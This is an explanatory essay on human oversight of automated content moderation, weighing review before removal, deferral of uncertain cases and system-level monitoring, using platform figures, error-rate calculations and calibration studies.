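# Human oversight of automated content moderation: review before action, human-in-command and monitoring afterwards

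## How automated moderation decides, and where people can stand

Content moderation is deciding which posts, videos and accounts may stay on an online platform, and how widely they may spread. The large platforms automate most of it because of the volume. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acts on millions of pieces of content every day, and at that scale mistakes are certain. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, calls the enforcement of speech rules online "only ever a matter of probability".

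Human oversight means that people check, correct or steer automated moderation systems. A person may approve a removal before it happens, review it if the user complains, or measure how the whole system behaves and change it. In *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, the philosopher Frank Dietrich (2024) argues that only monitoring of the whole system is feasible. Judging that claim requires some understanding of what the software does to a post and where a person could step in.

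### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a woman uploads a short video in which she reads out a racist message a stranger sent her and then explains what is wrong with it. The platform bans racist abuse but allows people to quote it in order to condemn it.

The platform first compares the upload with known banned content. Software turns the file into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a database of such hashes. Platforms use perceptual hashing, which fingerprints features a viewer would notice, such as the corners of shapes or the frequencies in a soundtrack, so a cropped or watermarked copy still produces a hash similar to the original's. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different string. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020)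 describe the highest-profile test that the big platforms' joint effort against terrorist content had faced up to then, the video of the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch. Users tried to upload it to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours. The company added hashes of about 800 versions to a shared database, and its systems blocked some 1.2 million of the attempts before anyone could watch, but roughly 300,000 got through.

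Matching goes wrong on near-copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that image with a menu bar, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching deletes the true headline along with the false one, while strict matching misses the screenshot.

The woman's video is new, so it matches nothing and moves on to prediction. The usual tool is a classifier, a statistical model that developers train on examples human reviewers have labelled as violating or harmless. It scores content that nobody has reviewed yet. In newer systems, a large language model does this job using the written rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a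 policy, given a prompt that combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts, so the score can depend on who is posting as well as on what they post.

Running a large model on every upload costs too much. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, explain how TikTok gets round this. A cheap "router" compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples and discards whatever does not resemble them, which is 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can also process images examines the rest and answers Yes or No to the question of whether the video violates the rule. The software then takes the model's raw scores for the two answers, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, and turns them into a probability:

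$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y}+e^{\ell_N}}$$

Raw scores of 2 for Yes and 0 for No give a probability of 0.88 for Yes. Out of 100 million uploads, 2.5 million would reach the better model. Any violation among the other 97.5 million would never reach it, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

A score does nothing until a rule attaches a consequence to it. At Meta one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Say the platform deletes at 0.95 and above and sends anything from 0.70 to 0.95 to a person. The woman's video contains the slur, clearly audible, and scores 0.96. The software deletes it. (At 0.80 a moderator would have seen it, perhaps with a model's help: *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that point reviewers to the relevant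 clause of the policy.)

Deletion is one kind of enforcement action, a term for anything a platform does to content or an account under its rules or the law. Gorwa and colleagues distinguish hard consequences, such as blocking and removal, from soft ones, such as flagging a post or ranking it lower. Soft consequences are easier to miss, and a user who doesn't know that her post has been demoted can't contest it. Any appeal therefore depends on the next step, a notice telling her what happened and how to object.

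If she appeals, the platform either restores the video or confirms the removal. Who decides varies. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new models beat Meta's existing systems in tests. People make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but for removed posts Meta says only that users can still appeal.

### Counting the mistakes

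Deleting the woman's video was an error, and discussing such errors in bulk requires a few standard measures. For example, a system might check 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule, and remove 900.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System removes it | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| System leaves it up | 280 | 98,820 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 180 wrongful removals are false positives, and the woman's video is one of them. The 280 missed violations are false negatives. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. Recall is the share of violating content that the system acted on, here 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

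The reported error rate depends heavily on the denominator. This platform could truthfully report that it removes fewer than two in every thousand innocent posts (180 of 99,000), or that one removal in five is wrong. Overall accuracy is the least informative figure, because the system gets 99.54% of posts right, while one that never removed anything would get 99%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the platform requires a higher score before it deletes, it might remove 500 posts, 475 of them rightly. Precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 47.5%; wrongful removals drop from 180 to 25, while missed violations rise from 280 to 525. A better model can improve both precision and recall, but the number of people wronged may not fall. When TikTok tested its new pipeline on live traffic across 12 kinds of violation, Wang and colleagues found 41% more actions and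 a 19% improvement in precision. If that 19% is a relative gain and precision started at 50%, 1,000 actions with 500 mistakes would have become about 1,410 actions with 570 mistakes.

Engineers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). For the table above it is 0.76. TikTok's best model scored 0.61 on its test set, against 0.37 for an older type of classifier, so at the setting that produced the 0.61, at least one of precision and recall was no higher than 61%. The router had already picked out the test videos as suspicious, which makes them harder to classify than average.

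Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. If 5,000 of 10 million views go to posts that break the rules, prevalence is 0.05%. One missed video that goes viral can raise it more than hundreds of missed posts that hardly anyone opens. Prevalence does not measure wrongful removals.

All of these figures also depend on someone's judgement of whether each post broke the rule. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, report that researchers who rechecked two widely used collections of labelled comments disputed 10 to 15% of the labels. The 180 in the table is therefore a rough estimate.

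### Who bears them

A wrongful removal first harms the speaker, but it also harms the people who would have heard her because, as Dietrich stresses, freedom of expression includes a right to learn what others think. The harm can also be financial. In 2020, small businesses lost revenue when Facebook's software took down harmless advertisements, and their owners could not work out what to change.

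Missed violations can also silence people. Dietrich argues that members of a group under attack may stop posting when they expect abuse in reply, which is a loss for their potential listeners too. Some of what stays up puts people in physical danger. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite the game developer Zoe Quinn, who had to leave home after someone posted the address on Twitter.

Overall error figures do not show how errors are distributed between groups. Dietrich imagines two hostile groups that insult each other in different slang. If the training data contain mostly one group's slang, the system will keep removing that group's posts and missing its rivals' attacks, yet precision and recall for the whole platform may look respectable. Similar problems have occurred in practice. According to Kiritchenko and colleagues, researchers found in 2019 that some leading toxicity detectors were 1.5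 times more likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and Black activists have reported that Facebook deleted posts in which they described racism they had experienced.

### Where a person can stand

In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up, named three approaches to human oversight of AI systems in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. The group said that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

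Unlike the later EU AI Act, the guidelines are not binding, but their terms are still in use, and their meanings are hard to pin down. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day, repeats the definitions in a footnote with one small change. It defines human-in-the-loop as "the human intervention" in every decision cycle, while the guidelines require only the capability to intervene. A moderation team that could stop any removal but reviews only one in a thousand meets the guidelines' definition but not the footnote's.

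Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023) depart much further from the guidelines in *Human agency and oversight*, a white paper from the testing company SGS and the research centre Know-Center. They equate human-in-command with a person's active involvement in all decisions, and give the example of someone using a calculator. This is the opposite of what the guidelines mean, but elsewhere in the paper they describe human-in-command as supervising a system's operation and deployment, which is close to the guidelines. They acknowledge that the field uses its terms vaguely and inconsistently. A company that puts people "in command" of its moderation may therefore mean that they approve every removal or none at all.

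These labels conflate whether a person acts before or after the enforcement action with whether that person examines a single case or the whole system. Combining these two distinctions gives four positions.

| | One case | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Ex-ante human review: a moderator examines the post, and only then does the platform act | Design: people write the rules, test the model and set its thresholds |
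| After the action | Complaint review: someone re-examines an action that the affected user contests | Ex-post monitoring: people measure the system's errors, usually from samples, in order to correct it |

Human-in-the-loop sits at the top left when a person must approve each removal. Human-on-the-loop is in the right-hand column. Human-in-command is also in that column but carries more authority, since people in command can switch the system off for some kinds of content or require that a moderator see certain cases first. Complaint review is harder to place because it concerns an individual, as human-in-the-loop does, but comes too late to prevent the removal and reaches only those who object. The European Commission's footnote includes the ability to override a system's decision in human-in-command, so a platform could classify its appeals desk that way too.

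Most large platforms have people in all four positions. Meta's staff write the policies and test the models, track accuracy after deployment, make what the company calls the most complex, high-impact decisions, and settle appeals over disabled accounts. Knowing that people work somewhere in the system therefore tells us very little about how any particular post was handled. The platform removed the woman's video, which scored 0.96, without a human decision. A person will decide on it only if she appeals and the platform gives the appeal to a human reviewer.

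"Before" can also mean different things. The legal scholars Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, contrast ex ante prevention, which keeps speech from reaching an audience, with ex post punishment of speech that has already appeared. They consider quick removal after a user flags a post formally ex post but close to ex ante in effect. Their reference point is publication, whereas ex-ante human review takes place before removal. If a moderator examines a post that has been online for two days and then takes it down, the review comes before the action but well after publication. Facebook's software blocked copies of the Christchurch video before publication, but no person checked each one first. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, uses "ex ante" for decisions made before any individual case arises, and wants lawmakers to concentrate on those.

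The first two kinds of "before" differ in whom a delay harms. If a platform leaves a post up until a moderator reviews it, the delay harms the people the post attacks or endangers, whereas holding the post back harms the speaker and her audience. Chiao and Harel think prevention is most appropriate for tightly specified, high-stakes acts under stable and widely shared norms. Posting a known recording of a massacre fits that description well, but a woman's video of herself reading out her hate mail does not, because whether it breaks the rule depends on why she is saying the words.

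## Human review before a removal takes effect

Under ex-ante human review, the software would only have proposed removing the woman's video about her hate mail. The case would have waited in a queue, with the score and the rule the video may have broken attached, until a moderator watched the video and confirmed or rejected the removal. The moderator might have listened past the slur, but that would have depended on luck.

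YouTube worked roughly like this before the pandemic. According to its blog post *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, software normally detects potentially harmful videos and sends them to reviewers, who clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Without the reviewers, YouTube would have to delete those videos too, or flag far fewer.

Dietrich doubts that a large network can check every deletion. He argues that there are too many and that hurried reviewers end up "rubber-stamping" whatever the system proposes. The platforms' own figures are a fairly good test of whether there are too many deletions to check, but rubber-stamping is harder to measure.

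### While the case waits

If the platform leaves a post up while it awaits review, more people see it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) examined takedown times on five platforms and found that removing illegal content within a day significantly reduces exposure to it, while removal after more than 46 days achieves nothing. It also warns that tight deadlines can harm free speech and the quality of moderation, and recommends immediate removal only in obvious cases.

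If a platform hides a post until someone has reviewed it, the author loses her audience for as long as the post is in the queue. For a call to join tomorrow's demonstration, a day's delay is as bad as deletion. Hiding a post is also an enforcement action, so a platform that hides first and reviews later has acted before any person has reviewed the post. Strict ex-ante review requires leaving the post up until that review is done. Hiding first may still be a good system, since users get a prompt review without having to request it.

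Which choice does less damage depends largely on how often the software is right. Let $p$ be the share of flagged posts that really break a rule, $h$ the harm from one view of a violating post, and $s$ the harm from one lost view of an innocent post. If both kinds of post would attract the same number of views during the wait, leaving them all up is better only when

$$(1-p)\,s > p\,h$$

The more accurate the software, the weaker the case for leaving flagged posts online until a person has reviewed them. If half the flags are wrong, waiting is justified when losing a view of an innocent post is worse than gaining a view of a violating one. TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions are correct. At that rate, the lost view would have to be about 41 times as bad to justify waiting, which is hard to argue when the violating posts are threats, though easier when they are mild insults.

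A wait of a day for review is realistic. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, so about one case in nine takes longer. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million EU moderation records in *Trading nuance for scale?* and found that manual moderation often involves longer delays than automated moderation.

### How many people it would take

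TikTok's EU disclosures make it possible to estimate how many moderators would be needed to check every automated removal. Between July and December 2025, the company removed about 112 million items in the EU, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. That makes about 105 million automated removals in 184 days, or 571,000 a day. A moderator who works seven hours and spends a minute on each case can check 420 a day, so checking them all would take about 1,360 moderators on shift each day, or 6,800 at five minutes per case.

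Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the 112 million removals included comments for the first time, so the average of one minute, which sounds short for a video, also covers comments. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) put removals at 27.8 million for the first half of 2025. If comments account for the whole increase, which is a guess, 20 seconds per comment and three minutes for everything else would average one minute.

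Because moderators take weekends and holidays, more must be employed than are on shift. If each works 220 days a year, keeping 1,360 people on shift every day requires employing about 2,250, and keeping 6,800 on shift requires about 11,300. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated. If those 3,738 people did nothing else, they would have a minute and three quarters to review each automated removal. The 2024 workforce would have had about three minutes.

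TikTok's moderators also handle user reports, appeals and the roughly six million removals that the company doesn't automate, so it would have to hire more people. At $20 an hour, reviewing the 2025 volume of automated removals would cost about $70 million a year in wages at one minute per case, or $350 million at five minutes.

Removals are only some of the actions that affect users. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the data files that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions on its own initiative, more than twice the number of removals. The EU's public database of individual decisions contained only 169 million for the same period, so the number of actions is uncertain. Facebook and Instagram together reported 228 million.

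The table compares several versions of the task. The worldwide rows use figures from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, which reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and that automation took down 152.6 million of them.

| What people would review on TikTok | Cases a day | Reviewers on shift at one minute | Reviewers on shift at five minutes |
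|---|---|---|---|
| Automated removals, EU, July–December 2025 | 571,000 | 1,360 | 6,800 |
| Automated removals, EU, January–June 2026 | 541,000 | 1,290 | 6,440 |
| All own-initiative actions, EU, July–December 2025 | 1.4 million | 3,350 | 16,700 |
| Automated video removals, worldwide, October–December 2025 | 1.7 million | 3,950 | 19,700 |
| Every video upload, worldwide, October–December 2025 | 381 million | 907,000 | 4.5 million |

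If a platform wanted people rather than software to find violations, they would have to review every upload, which is not feasible. Reviewing the automated removals takes about 1/230 as much labour, but it protects only against wrongful removals, because violations that the software misses never enter the review queue.

Dietrich's word "infeasible" is therefore too strong for removals. TikTok would need thousands of extra moderators in Europe, possibly more than it has ever reported there, but the obstacle is cost. EU law lets the company decide how much to spend. Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Digital Services Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources.

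Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated the cost of having people decide which hateful tweets to remove. They collected all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had native speakers label a sample of 540,000. They then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and moderators work down the list and decide what to remove. They deliberately assumed a slow, expensive review process, with moderators paid 20 dollars an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study.

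Most of that labour goes into reading harmless tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the software's ranking by hatefulness alone. Based on the study's averages, moderators would have to read roughly 2.5 million tweets a day to find some 112,000 hateful ones, or about 22 for each one found. Confirming removals that software has proposed takes much less work, if the proposals are mostly right.

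#### Languages and bad days

Total headcounts also overstate capacity, because not every moderator can take every case. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had 1,498 moderators for English, six for Estonian, eight for Croatian (who also handled Serbian) and none for Maltese or Irish. Six people working seven-hour shifts 220 days a year are barely enough to keep one moderator on duty around the clock. If TikTok required prior approval for every removal, a Maltese post would have to wait indefinitely or go to someone reading a translation.

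The number of moderators needed also depends on how well the software works in a language. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result. With the staff Twitter reported, English, French and German users would have had meaningful protection, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users almost none.

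Suppose a platform has staff to review 600,000 cases a day and normally receives 571,000. If a riot or an election doubles the number for one day, 542,000 cases are left over. With spare capacity of 29,000 cases a day, the team needs almost 19 days to clear them. It can review the most dangerous cases first, but then the rest wait even longer.

A surge in uploads may consist largely of copies, which makes human review more manageable. At one minute each, reviewing the 1.5 million attempts to upload the Christchurch video would have taken about 3,570 moderators a working day. One human decision on the original could cover every exact copy, though not every altered one.

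### What the reviewer adds

Suppose the platform hires enough reviewers. If 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions are correct and the rate is the same for removals, about 13,700 of the 571,000 daily removals are wrong, or one in 42. Of the 420 cases a reviewer handles in a shift, about 410 would simply need approval.

People also make mistakes on those 410. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrongful removals but mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones, each day they save about 11,000 innocent posts and leave some 27,900 violating posts online. Precision rises from 97.6% to 99.5%, which benefits speakers, but the total number of errors more than doubles. To avoid increasing that total, reviewers could wrongly reject no more than about 2% of the correct removals. Someone who considers a wrongful removal much worse than a missed violation might still accept the trade-off.

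The calculation assumes that reviewers check the system's decisions properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI, describes two forms of it from aviation and the monitoring of automated systems: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system fails to flag. Review before removal is exposed mainly to the first. The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort, as did those with a more favourable view of AI.

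That was a labelling task rather than professional moderation, but the point about effort probably carries over. Many interfaces could have the same flaw, for instance if they let a moderator confirm a suggestion with one click but require a written reason to reject it. On moderation itself, *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and their judgements came to match the software's output closely.

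A platform would struggle to see this in its approval rate, because perfect reviewers would approve 97.6% of proposals and reviewers who never looked would approve 100%. A rate of 98 or 99% is therefore hard to interpret. The platform can learn more by adding test cases whose correct answers it already knows. It can also hide the score until the reviewer has decided, although she will still know why the case is in her queue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

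Ben Green is more pessimistic in his 2022 study *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it lends legitimacy to faulty systems. Green studied government rather than social media, but the same worry applies to a moderator who approves 420 removals a day, because her approval would make a wrongful removal look carefully considered.

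#### The work itself

Heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, as *Power Echoes* notes, and *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) says people are often tempted to leave tedious labelling decisions to the model. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, point to documented harm to reviewers' well-being from disturbing content. Pay is often poor too. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recalls that a long-time Meta contractor in Africa was labelled a "sweatshop" for how it treated its minimally paid moderators.

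Reviewing every removal would add to the strain on moderators. A moderator who confirms removals from an accurate system sees almost nothing but violations, whereas one who checks a random sample sees mostly harmless posts, such as holiday videos and arguments about football. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) gives sparing moderators from burnout as one of the reasons to automate. Shorter shifts, more breaks and second opinions on difficult cases would help, but they would all raise the headcounts in the table.

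Combining people with software doesn't guarantee high precision either. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged posts that the social network Bluesky's hybrid human-AI system had moderated. They considered 83.7% unsafe and the rest, about one in six, harmless. Their judgement doesn't settle whether the posts broke Bluesky's rules, and the figure doesn't show how many of the posts a person had seen. It is still well below the 97.6% that TikTok reports for decisions made without people, though the gap partly reflects the different ways the two figures were produced.

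### People and models compared

The evidence on whether software moderates better than human reviewers depends heavily on which people, models and posts are compared. Asking reviewers to approve the software's decisions looks pointless if the software is simply better than they are.

Levi and colleagues compared models with professional reviewers at classifying 1,500 videos by whether they posed a risk to advertisers. The videos covered three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The reviewers were more accurate overall, though some models matched or exceeded their recall in two categories. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, which vets videos for advertisers. Professional reviewers also supplied the reference labels, which probably favoured the human reviewers. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several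 generations old.

Tonneau and colleagues tested automatic classifiers on a representative sample of tweets and found none that combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1, a newer model, caught most of the hate speech but also flagged much harmless content. The other classifiers confused hate with ordinary rudeness or with people quoting hate. The researchers conclude that dropping human review would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. Models have improved since, so this argument is weaker for the systems of late 2026 than for those of 2025.

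Meta says its newer systems already outperform human reviewers. In March 2026 it reported that its AI had caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with an error rate over 60% lower. In November, while cutting back on human reviewers, it gave the Guardian broader figures, which Dupré quotes: on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more violations. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* had reported the same numbers in July, citing the Financial Times, and attributed them to internal tests.

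Meta's statement doesn't include the human error rate. Making 13% fewer mistakes would mean 13,000 fewer wrongful removals per million if people get 10% of removals wrong, but only 2,600 if they get 2% wrong. Meta also doesn't define a mistake, which might or might not include missed violations, or say which humans it used for comparison. Its March page describes comparisons with its most experienced reviewers, who would be much harder to beat than a contractor with a minute per case.

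An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues had urged Meta to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

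Some mistakes matter far more than others. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that in autumn 2026 the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. An error rate counts each of these mistakes the same as a deleted joke. A person could have looked at all three accounts in a few minutes.

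For ex-ante review, the most important omission is that Meta compares the model with human reviewers rather than with the model and reviewers together. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still catch some of its mistakes, as the example with 80% and 5% shows. How many depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same posts. Requiring both to agree before a removal will save many innocent posts if their errors are independent, but if they share blind spots, the reviewer will approve the model's worst decisions. According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Testing the model and reviewers together would settle the question better than comparing one with the other.

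### YouTube without its reviewers

The closest thing to such a test came in March 2020, when the pandemic forced YouTube to close moderation offices and it let its software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. That April, York and McSherry (2020), who write for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that platforms should treat such automation as an emergency measure. They returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

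Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the figures for the quarters before and after the change. The percentages for reinstated videos can be calculated from those figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
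| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts removals in the first quarter at 5.6 million, which barely changes the picture.)

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The 159,000 additional appeals produced 120,000 additional reinstatements, a success rate of about 75%. Videos that reviewers would previously have kept up seem to be over-represented among these appeals.

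These figures don't give the true error rate. YouTube reversed 161,000 removals in the second quarter, so at least that many were wrong by its own later judgement. If the 50% success rate of appeals held for every removal, 5.7 million would have been wrong. The real number was probably far lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and nobody outside the company can say what the rest contained.

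YouTube says that, besides operating without reviewers, it deliberately lowered its threshold for removing content and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It also put extra staff on appeals. Some of the additional mistakes therefore came from the lower threshold. But the two changes are linked, because a platform that has no reviewers to discard false alarms must choose between more wrongful removals and more missed violations, while reviewers would let it flag widely.

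Facebook, with many of its moderators at home too, instead erred on the side of removing less, according to Tubefilter. Its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%, and removals for child sexual abuse dropped by almost half. The loss of reviewers hurt the people whom that content harmed, and they had no removal to appeal against.

YouTube still required human review before issuing most strikes that spring. A strike is a formal penalty against a channel, and the company decided not to issue one for a video its software had removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence that the video broke its rules.

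## Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Moderators who review every removal mostly confirm correct decisions. It is cheaper to let software act alone when its score indicates near certainty and have moderators review only the doubtful posts. Platforms usually do this with two thresholds: software removes posts that score above the upper one and leaves up those that score below the lower one, and a person decides on the posts in between. Researchers call this selective classification or learning to defer.

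The thresholds for the woman's video, 0.70 and 0.95, were invented, but a platform can derive its own from what mistakes cost. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets the choice up as follows. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks a rule, $C_m$ the cost of a missed violation, $C_w$ the cost of a wrongful removal and $C_r$ the cost of a review. Leaving the post up costs $pC_m$ on average, removing it costs $(1-p)C_w$, and asking a person costs $C_r$, if that person's decision settles the matter. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

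$$\frac{C_r}{C_m} < p < 1-\frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

Thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 imply that a missed violation costs about 1.4 times as much as a review, and a wrongful removal 20 times as much. If reviews become more expensive, the band narrows from both ends, so the software removes posts at a lower level of certainty.

### A million posts

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. The software removes 7,000 posts, 95% of which break a rule, sends 10,000 to moderators and leaves the other 983,000 up. The moderators judge 90% of the harmless posts and 90% of the violating posts correctly.

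| | Posts | Violating | Harmless | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes | 7,000 | 6,650 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Moderators decide | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Software leaves up | 983,000 | 1,350 | 981,650 | 0 | 1,350 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,150 | 1,550 |

If the platform had no moderators and left the middle group up, it would miss 3,350 violations instead of 1,550, but would wrongly remove only 350 posts instead of 1,150. The moderators catch 1,800 violations but wrongly remove 800 posts. They account for most of the wrongful removals because four in five of the posts they see are harmless. Reviewing the middle group reduces the total number of errors only if the moderators are right more than 80% of the time.

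About 31% of the moderators' removals are wrong, compared with 5% of the software's. The software handles the easy cases and moderators get the uncertain ones, so its lower error rate doesn't mean it would do better than they do on the same cases.

The two-threshold rule also saves less labour than it appears to. Moderators read only 1% of all posts, but those 10,000 cases are more than the 7,000 automated removals they could check instead. Under the rule, nobody checks those removals because the posts have high scores. If moderators checked them as well, with the same accuracy, they would prevent the removal of 315 of the 350 innocent posts but leave 665 violating ones online.

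### Confident mistakes

Dietrich objects to this. Every post has to go into one of three groups (hate speech, no hate speech or hard case), and at this volume only the AI system can do the sorting. The choice of posts for human review, a crucial step, therefore happens without human oversight. He sees no reason to expect a system to recognise hard cases better than it judges them, because context makes both tasks difficult. His examples include irony, critical quotation and slurs that a minority has reclaimed, sometimes as a greeting. If certain words are enough to produce a high score, the system treats such posts as easy cases and deletes them.

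The woman's video, which the software deleted at 0.96, fits this description. In the table she is one of the 350.

The objection is partly right, since a rule that sends only doubtful posts to people will always miss the posts that the software misjudges with confidence. Dietrich also claims that the software doesn't give doubtful scores to the posts it misjudges. If so, choosing posts for review by score would be no better than choosing them at random. Dietrich argues for this empirical claim without measuring it, but several studies from 2026 offer some evidence on it.

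### What the scores are worth

One reply to Dietrich is that engineers can improve the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 95% of the posts scoring 0.95 break the rule. Thresholds derived from costs work only if the model is roughly calibrated.

Yadav tested a cheap commercial model, which the paper doesn't name, on 142,658 online comments. The dataset gives the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic, so a platform that deleted everything above 0.95 would have deleted many comments that only about half its users found toxic. One sarcastic comment, which mocked another user for blaming 49 dead victims, scored 0.96 although only 30% of raters found it toxic.

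The model's confidence had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04), and Yadav reports that it was often most confident about the sarcastic and coded comments that divided the raters. Dietrich's worry is justified, at least for this model. The model costs about $25 per million comments, so it is attractive for screening everything. Yadav also tested 14 much larger models on only 56 comments. Their average gap between stated probability and actual frequency ranged from about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the sample is too small to rank the models reliably.

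Poor calibration is fairly easy to reduce. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for Yes and No by a constant $T$ before turning them into a probability:

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y/T}}{e^{\ell_Y/T}+e^{\ell_N/T}}$$

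The best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model, and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With $T = 2.7$, the woman's score would fall from 0.96 to 0.76 and her video would go to a moderator. But so would every other post that had scored 0.96, and the software could delete on its own only posts that had originally scored above 0.9996. If the platform doesn't have enough moderators for the much longer queue, it has to lower the upper threshold, and the software will delete her video without review, as before. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the posts, so a platform with enough moderators for the 10,000 most doubtful cases would pick the same 10,000 before and after.

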